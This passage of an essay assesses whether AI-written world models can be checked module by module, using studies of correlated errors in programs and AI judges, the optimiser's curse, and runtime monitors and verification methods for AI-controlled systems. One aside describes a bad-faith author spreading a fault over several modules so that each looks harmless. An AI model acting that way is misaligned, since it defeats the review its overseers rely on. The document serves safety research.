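Suppose twenty modules should each include temperature, and each module's author has a 5% chance of leaving it out. If the twenty authors err independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one module lacks temperature. But reviewers would probably notice, because the neighbouring modules would supply or take as input a temperature that the faulty module doesn't include.

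Now suppose one AI writes all twenty, and a single habit decides whether it includes temperature. The chance of any omission falls to 5%, which is a real advantage. When it happens, though, all twenty modules leave temperature out together. No contract mentions it, and the wiring check passes. Disagreement between modules gives many faults away, and a shared mistake produces none. (An author acting in bad faith could also spread a fault over several modules so that each looks harmless alone.)

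The classic evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes comes from human programmers. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind this approach, that separately written programs fail independently.

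Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as you would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently, and on two tests eight versions failed together.

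About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They didn't blame the instructions, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, running various language models, produced 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which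 can be larger.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a voting group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, which is no better than the average single program. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the mistakes that programs shared.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve language models, most of them now old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Using different models therefore helped, whereas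 asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is discouraging for world models, because a second opinion would be most useful in edge cases such as an unprecedented drought.

In these experiments every author writes the same program, whereas the modules of a world model describe different things. The results therefore apply most directly when an auditor commissions a second model of the same reservoir as a check on the first. They are weaker evidence that an AI's mistake about reservoirs will recur in its model of a hospital. Knight and Leveson similarly caution that their programs were small and that many faults in large systems occur where the parts connect.

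### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer's approval of a module is weaker evidence if the reviewer would have made the same mistakes as the author. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

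Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. An AI reviewer that also treats temperature as irrelevant would approve the reservoir module for the same reason.

The obvious answer is to use more reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel contains about as much information as

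k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding similar judges without limit would never bring the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions, so people share errors as well, but fewer.

Other studies differ on how bad the problem is, but all find it:

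- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more closely related among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.
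- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, and the best single model on 91%.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failure patterns in programming tests were more distinct from those of other models, which partly conflicts with Kim and Hossain. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and Nogueira and colleagues tested only twelve models. It would be unwise to assume that a better reviewer is also more independent until someone measures this on world models.

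Voting is also the wrong way to use a panel of reviewers, because one reviewer who notices the missing temperature is enough if somebody follows up the objection. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer 98% of the time. In Kohli's figures, the majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 questions. All nine judges agreed on only 319, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Sending every disputed question to people would have left 29 errors instead of 280, but people would have had to settle 681 questions.

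That is a large improvement, but a project with few human reviewers might not be able to do the reviewing it requires. The remaining 29 errors are worrying because all nine judges agreed on the wrong answer, so nothing would have prompted a person to check.

### Why a planner makes the errors worse

A planner compares many plans and chooses the one the model rates highest. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overrates it. Choosing the highest rating selects for both, so the chosen plan usually turns out worse than the model predicted. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

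Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's rating of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the plans are equally good, the one with the highest rating is the one with the largest error, and it is overrated by about 3.2 on average.

Now suppose a plan's rating is a sum over 25 modules, each of which contributes its own error with a standard deviation of 1. The result depends on whether the modules tend to be wrong about the same plans:

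| How the 25 modules err | Standard deviation of the total error | How much the top-rated plan is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | about 16 |
| With a correlation of 0.2 | 12 | about 39 |
| All together | 25 | about 81 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of modules, but shared errors don't cancel. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.2 among AI judges, though the figure for modules by one author could be quite different.

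Shared errors matter much more here than the number of plans compared. Comparing a million plans instead of 1,000 would raise each figure in the last column by only about half, while going from independent to fully shared errors multiplies the figure by five.

Assuming that all the plans are equally good exaggerates the problem when errors are small. With a single error of standard deviation 1, the top-rated plan would be overrated by about 2.3 instead of 3.2 if the plans' true quality also had a standard deviation of 1. But when 25 modules err together, true differences of that size hardly matter, and the top-rated plan is still overrated by about 81.

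Leaving out temperature affects the choice of plan because it doesn't raise every plan's rating equally. It makes no difference to a plan that runs the station gently through the summer, but it raises the rating of one that runs the station at full capacity in August. The planner will therefore tend to choose the second kind of plan, although it has no information about temperature and no intention of exploiting the omission. The verifier uses the same model, so it may well approve the plan.

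A sound overapproximation would prevent this, since its limits would hold for every plan, including the one the planner chose. But if the limits fail for even one plan in 1,000, and that failure makes the plan look best, the planner will choose it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar danger in safety specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a capable AI optimises for that measure (Goodhart's law). They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep raising its score.

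The same idea would help with planning. Suppose the operators choose at random among all plans rated above some threshold, and that the plans are again equally good and the rating error has a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is 2 below the plans' true value, nearly every plan passes, and the chosen one is overrated by only about 0.06 on average. If the threshold is 2 above the true value, one plan in 44 passes, and the chosen one is overrated by about 2.4. Choosing any good enough plan therefore works well when safe plans are plentiful. It helps much less in a valley with a severe drought, where few plans look acceptable and those that do may look that way because of the model's mistakes.

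### The case for using an author that nobody trusts

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. They want AI developers, like those in other dangerous industries, to have to state the premises behind a claim of safety so that regulators or the public can dispute them. For example, an outsider who reads the list of interfaces for the river valley can object that it lacks temperature. That objection is harder to raise against a neural network whose assumptions are implicit in its training data.

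Letting outsiders raise objections is a strong reply to the problem of shared blind spots, because they needn't share the AI's training or its view of what matters. It works only if someone thinks of the objection and the model is clear enough for outsiders to follow.

They next argue that an untrustworthy author does no harm if someone checks its output. Finding a proof may take great skill, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. They also suggest training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world and has little opportunity to seek power.

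In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a small example in which a neural network had learned to add numbers, but nobody knew how. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code. A proof in the Dafny language then showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data, however badly the network itself might have generalised.

The argument works for addition because mathematics defines exactly what a correct answer is, but it doesn't extend fully to an AI that writes a world model. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the reservoir module, but not that real reservoirs behave like the module. Restricting the AI's knowledge wouldn't work either, since an AI that writes models of reservoirs has to know about reservoirs.

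Finally, the defenders argue that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world. Someone who tests an AI system, for instance, assumes that the world will keep resembling the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means. They add that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate models of the world to be possible.

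This argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects world models and trusts testing instead, but it is less persuasive as a defence of module review. An AI that plans well must have a good model in some form, yet it may be unable to write that model as modules that people can judge.

The defenders also have a partial remedy for overconfidence. Bengio in particular has developed the idea of an AI that keeps a Bayesian mixture of many models, so that it can notice when an action seems dangerous under any credible model. This helps if the models disagree about what matters, but if they all leave out temperature, the AI will be confidently wrong however many it keeps.

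### The case that open-ended settings are too hard to model

The main critic, Andrew Dickson, doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats well enough for a proof to mean much. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers the proposal for DNA machines that refuse to make anything harmful. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes.

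One reader objected that this criticism attacks a stronger claim than the defenders make, since they propose to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain known pathogens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, similarly argues that a useful model can leave out most of the detail. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

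Approximating the rubber with three springs is a fair example of leaving out detail successfully. But the engineers knew that the rubber mattered, and they could test whether three springs were enough by playing more table tennis. Ammann notes that their approximation has no proven limit on its error.

Dickson gives the defenders a harder case, a chatbot that mustn't spread misinformation. Its makers can't know whether someone will repeat an answer in a speech, post it online or email it to a stranger, or even whose minds the world model should include. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point by asking how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

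Dalrymple and colleagues would describe people by a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier prove safety for all of them. For a driver near a self-driving car, the set might be small enough to be useful. For someone talking to a very persuasive AI, a complete set might have to include almost any action, so no conversation would pass. If the AI author trims the set to let some conversations through, the safety proof depends on its judgement of what people might do. One commenter on Ammann's reply calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", but likes the proposal to watch for anomalies while the system runs. Someone else broadly agrees with that criticism but thinks enough of the overall plan can be saved to be useful, particularly the work on software security.

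Dickson also expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models. He expected it to offer major help with the most serious threats only once it was far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. AI has improved a great deal since Dickson wrote this in 2024. It has helped to prove an operating-system kernel correct, and it can write working models of games from a few minutes of play or less. But the distinction between proving and modelling still matters, because an AI can see that something is wrong when a proof fails, but not when a model simply leaves out a variable such as temperature.

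The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks that many papers on formal verification claim too much, likes the technique and favours pursuing several approaches at once. Ammann claims only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed. They disagree mostly about how far the method can extend beyond settings where people already know which quantities matter. It could probably be applied to a power station, but probably not to a conversation with the public.

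In ARIA's 2026 programme thesis, Ammann writes that scientific fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology and ecology, may require checking models for consistency instead of correctness. This is sensible where nobody can yet establish what is correct, but it would give little protection against an AI author with a single blind spot, because its modules would all be consistent with one another.

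The thesis also lists the AI agents' alignment and reliability as an open question. The programme assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal work without being trusted blindly, but Ammann writes that the size of the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. The programme is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether it should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

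## What can catch the interactions that module review misses?

Checks on the joined model can catch many of these interactions, but the right check depends on where the fault lies. Proofs, automated searches and agreement tests mostly compare the model with itself. They can find a dangerous loop or a contradiction between modules, but not a connection that every module leaves out, such as the power station warming its own reservoir. Finding a missing connection takes information from outside the model, which can come from people who ask how an accident might happen, a model that somebody else built, or measurements of the real system.

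### Proving the property on the joined model

The most direct check is to join the modules and have a program try to prove that the combined model meets the safety specification, without using contracts. A model checker does this by visiting every state the combined model can reach. In the crude model of the reservoir and the station, it would find that cooling falls below 80% if the controller always holds back 5% of the pumps' electricity. It would also settle cases where the wiring check fails only because a contract guarantees less than its module delivers.

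The obstacle is the number of states. Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024), in *Recomposition*, measured this on two-phase commit, a protocol for database transactions. With nine databases, TLC, a standard model checker, finished in nearly ten minutes after visiting 10.3 million states. With ten, it had checked more than 48 million states after an hour and hadn't finished. A program that checked a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years for the composite with 10²⁰ states.

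Dardik and colleagues' tool splits the protocol into components, regroups them, and checks the groups. It handled at most 145,176 states at once for nine databases, and 481,550 for ten, which took about a minute. But dividing a model doesn't always save time. On 33 test problems, with groupings chosen by hand, the tool was faster on 14, TLC on 14, and they tied on five. The tool was always faster when the protocol split into at least four components, which is encouraging for world models with many modules.

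### A flight-control system proved both ways

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, used both approaches on one system, the guidance and controls of a simulated twin-engine airliner. A different NASA centre had built the simulator, so they came to it much as an outside auditor would. They wrote 20 safety properties and tried to prove each one directly:

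- They proved 11 directly, in about two seconds each.
- They proved six only by combining statements about components. The direct proof had failed after five hours, and two other tools had failed as well.
- They couldn't prove three, because the simulator left out the equipment or function concerned, such as the spoilers on the wings.

One of the six properties is that the autopilot can make the aircraft climb at a requested rate. A program proved that this property follows from four statements. The mode logic switches on the flight-path controller when the pilot selects it. The mode logic also keeps the altitude controller off unless the pilot selects that controller. The altitude controller sends no commands while it is off. The flight-path controller steers towards the requested climb rate.

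The third statement was false in the original simulator, where the altitude controller produced output even when it was off. Someone reviewing only the flight-path controller could not have noticed this. Brat and colleagues also found that the pilot's manual controls didn't properly override the autopilot. They traced both faults to parts missing from the simulator and added those parts.

However, the proof about climbing shows only that the autopilot sends a command in the right direction. Whether the aircraft then climbs depends on aerodynamic behaviour that the proof assumes. All but eight of the requirements needed assumptions about physics, which experts confirmed by judgement.

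### Searching for a run that goes wrong

A program can also search for a run of the composite that breaks the specification, either by simulating runs at random or, in bounded model checking, by covering every run up to a fixed number of steps. An auditor can replay a failing run to see what happened.

Time-limited search and random simulation can both miss failures. When the controller holds back 5%, cooling first drops below 80% in the ninth hour, so a search limited to eight hours would find nothing wrong. Random simulation can take a long time to find rare failures. If the specification fails in one simulated year out of 10,000, it takes about 30,000 simulated years to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

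A search also needs to know what each component assumes about its inputs, and often nobody has written this down. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, have AI agents infer these assumptions from the places where one function calls another, and a solver check them. One of their examples is a function that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four are available:

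1. An agent reads the function and its callers and proposes an assumption, that the function receives an address that isn't empty.
2. The solver finds a failure that this assumption allows, in which fewer than four readable bytes follow the address.
3. The system checks whether any caller could cause the failure. None can, because they all check the length of the data first.
4. The agent strengthens the assumption to require four readable bytes. The solver confirms that the function is now safe, and every caller has to meet the stronger assumption.

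Without the third step, an agent could make any failure disappear by assuming it never happens. The system therefore accepts a stronger assumption only if the solver finds no known caller that would violate it.

Sun and colleagues ran the system on the 600 functions of an operating-system kernel written with a lot of help from AI. It reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. On 29 programs built from Linux drivers, each with a known error, the solver alone found 10 errors, and the agents and solver together found 18. The Linux maintainers have accepted 14 fixes based on the system's findings. The researchers estimate that checking the kernel cost about 15 cents per function.

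The system traces a suspected failure back through the chain of callers one call at a time. It then tries to run the whole chain, because steps that are each possible alone may not be possible together. Auditors who check a world model's connections in pairs face the same problem.

Sun and colleagues point out that their results hold only up to the search limit and that callers outside the program may violate the assumptions. In a world model, the weather can violate a module's assumptions in the same way. For example, the reservoir module might be built on the assumption that no drought lasts longer than sixty days, and nothing in the other modules would conflict with that assumption.

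### Do the modules agree with each other?

Two modules often describe the same quantity, and a program can check whether they agree. Robinson (2016) does this with sheaves in *Sheaf and duality methods for analyzing multi-model systems*. A sheaf records which quantities each model describes and how to calculate the shared quantities from them. The models are consistent if one set of values satisfies all of them.

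Real models rarely agree exactly, so Dietz and Robinson (2026), in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, measure how far they are from agreeing. (Their running example is whether a person's two eyes are seeing the same scene.) In its usual form, their measure, the consistency radius, is

√((w₁d₁)² + (w₂d₂)² + …)

Each d is the gap between a shared quantity's value and the value one model implies, and each w is a weight. A radius of zero means perfect agreement.

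Suppose the reservoir module predicts that the station receives 100 units of water, while the station module, working backwards from its electricity output, implies 94. The best compromise is 97, which leaves each module off by 3. With weights of 1, the radius is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. If each figure normally has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, a radius at least this large would arise by chance about once in 45,000 cases, so something is wrong.

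This test can reveal the warming of the reservoir, but only with real measurements. If both figures come from the composite, they agree because neither accounts for temperature. Suppose a meter shows that the real reservoir released 100 units. The real station is making less electricity because the water is warm, so the station module calculates from that output that the station received only 94. The gap shows that something is missing, but not that it is temperature.

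Checking agreement between modules can take little work. *Sheaves as a Means to Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* (Gibson, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that if every pair of engineering teams agrees on the values at their shared interfaces, their designs fit together into exactly one overall design. Ten teams need only 45 comparisons. The result covers only the interfaces that someone has listed.

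It also requires each team to commit to particular values. Suppose that in one module irrigation runs exactly when the pumps run, in a second the pumps run exactly when the station is at full power, and in a third irrigation runs exactly when the station is not at full power. Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three can't. Dietz and Robinson note that finding values that satisfy every model is NP-complete for nearly all their examples, so no known method is fast on every large case.

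Modules that agree in an average year may disagree in a drought. Most consistency checks use fixed values, but *Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development* (2026) estimates how the disagreement between models changes as uncertain inputs vary. It saves computation by combining approximate runs with accurate ones.

### Working backwards from the accident

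Nancy Leveson developed a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which no component fails. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent, so the analysts don't depend on the model's list of connections. For the reservoir and the power station, they would work through three steps:

1. **Name the losses and draw the control loops.** The loss is a station without cooling. The controller sends electricity to the pumps and gets the water level as feedback.
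2. **List the control actions that could be dangerous.** The controller might cut the pumps' electricity when the station needs more cooling.
3. **Ask how each one could happen.** The controller might cut the electricity because the reservoir is nearly full. The analysts then have to ask whether a full reservoir guarantees cooling, and it doesn't if the water is warm.

The method gives people a reason to think of temperature, but they may still overlook it. Its main drawback is the amount of experts' time it takes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method to AI developers, and argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be confident of having found every significant risk. That argument is reasonable, but a systematic method can also miss risks.

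*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail. Twenty-one students applied the methods to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

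The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA than with either of the older methods, but they also needed more time. This evidence for STPA is modest because the students were beginners and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had left out, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

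### Building a second model

Auditors could commission a second model of the whole system and run both models on the same plans. If the second team thought of temperature, its model would predict less electricity than the first from a station running at full capacity in August. The disagreement would show that at least one model is wrong, but not which. If both teams forgot temperature, the models would agree. The experiments with separately written programs show that separate authors do make the same mistakes.

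A full second model could double the modelling work, but a coarse one may be enough. For example, many power stations turn less than half of their fuel's energy into electricity. A one-page energy budget would lead reviewers to ask where the rest goes, and much of it goes into the cooling water.

The overlap between two independent reviews also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. On the operating-system kernel, Sun and colleagues' system found confirmed bugs in 13 functions. FM-Agent, which writes contracts in ordinary language, found them in 20, including four of those 13. If the two systems found faults independently, this overlap would suggest that FM-Agent finds about 31% of faulty functions. The kernel would then have about 65 faulty functions, of which the two systems together found 29.

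The true number could be lower, because the systems tend to find different kinds of bug. FM-Agent found six cases where a function violated its documented behavior or performed steps in the wrong order, and the other system found none. The true number could also be higher if there are bugs that both systems tend to miss. Even so, when two competent reviewers of a world model raise mostly different objections, it is probably worth adding a third.

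### Comparing predictions with the whole system

The composite's predictions can also be compared with records of the real reservoir and station working together. If the records include a hot summer, the comparison will show that the composite predicts too much electricity for that summer. Testing the station module alone against data from the same summer would also show this error.

Only joint records can reveal a cause that two modules share. In the hospital example, a composite that treats water and electricity failures as independent predicts that both supplies will fail on the same day about 0.4 times in ten years. If the supplies fail only during droughts, as in the coin-toss version, the expected number is about 18. Ten years of records would make the error obvious, unless those years had no drought.

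Records are much less useful for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of losing cooling is below 1% a year, you would need about 300 years of operation without a loss. Several similar stations could together supply those years, but their records would not include an unprecedented drought.

Formal proof and comparison with data catch different faults. The builders of the airliner simulator compared its behaviour with that of an experimental aircraft before releasing it, but Brat and colleagues still found that the altitude controller produced output when it was off. Their proofs, however, relied on assumptions about physics that only a real aircraft could test.

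### Watching the system in operation

Some errors in a model will show up only when the AI controller is in use. A monitor can check whether what happens fits what the model allows, and hand control to a simpler backup if it doesn't.

ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, automatically derives runtime monitors from a model already proved safe. Each monitor checks whether the model permits the change between two successive measurements. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a safety proof applies to a real system only if the model describes that system adequately, and the monitor tests this while the system runs. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

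In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020), Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues suggest generating a monitor from each component's contract, which would also help to find the faulty component. They consider this especially useful for components that are hard to verify in other ways.

The station's monitor would detect that electricity output was lower than the model allows for the amount of water supplied. The great advantage of monitoring is that it could do this without a thermometer, even if nobody had thought of temperature.

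The backup has to act while it can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system is easier to verify than the main controller because its task is simpler, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes.

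Monitoring has several weaknesses:

- **The backup may rest on the same mistake.** If it responds to falling output by sending more electricity to the pumps, the reservoir stays full of warm water.
- **Slow changes can escape.** Suppose the monitor allows output to change by 1% a day, and warming reduces it by 0.1% a day. After ninety days, output is down by about 9% without a single alarm. Comparing long-run predictions as well would catch this.
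- **Cautious models raise fewer alarms.** If a model allows the water supply to be anywhere from 60% to 100% of normal, a monitor based on it will accept any value in that range.
- **False alarms add up.** If each of twenty modules has an hourly check that is wrong once in a thousand times, operators will get about 175 false alarms a year and may start to ignore them.
- **Some actions can't be undone.** A reservoir warms over weeks, which leaves time to respond. A machine that makes DNA to order has no backup once a dangerous sequence has reached the customer.

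### How much of the saving is left?

In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) make the optimistic case for modularity. They divide a company's refund department into six modules and prove one property of each. From these properties they derive that every customer's claim eventually gets an answer. They expect very large gains from this approach but don't measure its costs. Their example also has no physical side effects that module review could miss.

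Brat and colleagues recorded about three person-months of effort. Building the compositional arguments took about a week, and running the proofs took less. They spent about two weeks on assumptions about physics and another two on expressing the requirements in terms of the model. They spent most of the remaining time preparing tools and models and working towards a safety case. Joining the components' proofs therefore took less time than deciding what to prove and what to assume.

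The checks that compare a model with itself probably leave most of the labor savings from modular review intact, at least where people have written good contracts. AI is also reducing the work these checks require.

Measurements, hazard analysis and monitoring add to the cost, but an undivided model would need them too. They therefore reduce the percentage that modularity saves, but not the amount. Suppose reviewing a whole model would cost $10 million, reviewing its modules and wiring costs $2 million, and these other checks cost $20 million either way. Modularity then reduces the total from $30 million to $22 million, a saving of 27%, compared with 80% on review alone.

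The saving is larger when the model changes often. If someone revises one module without changing its contract, reviewers need to check only that module, and the proofs about the others still hold. The comparison with whole-system data must still be rerun, because improving one module can expose an error that another module was masking.
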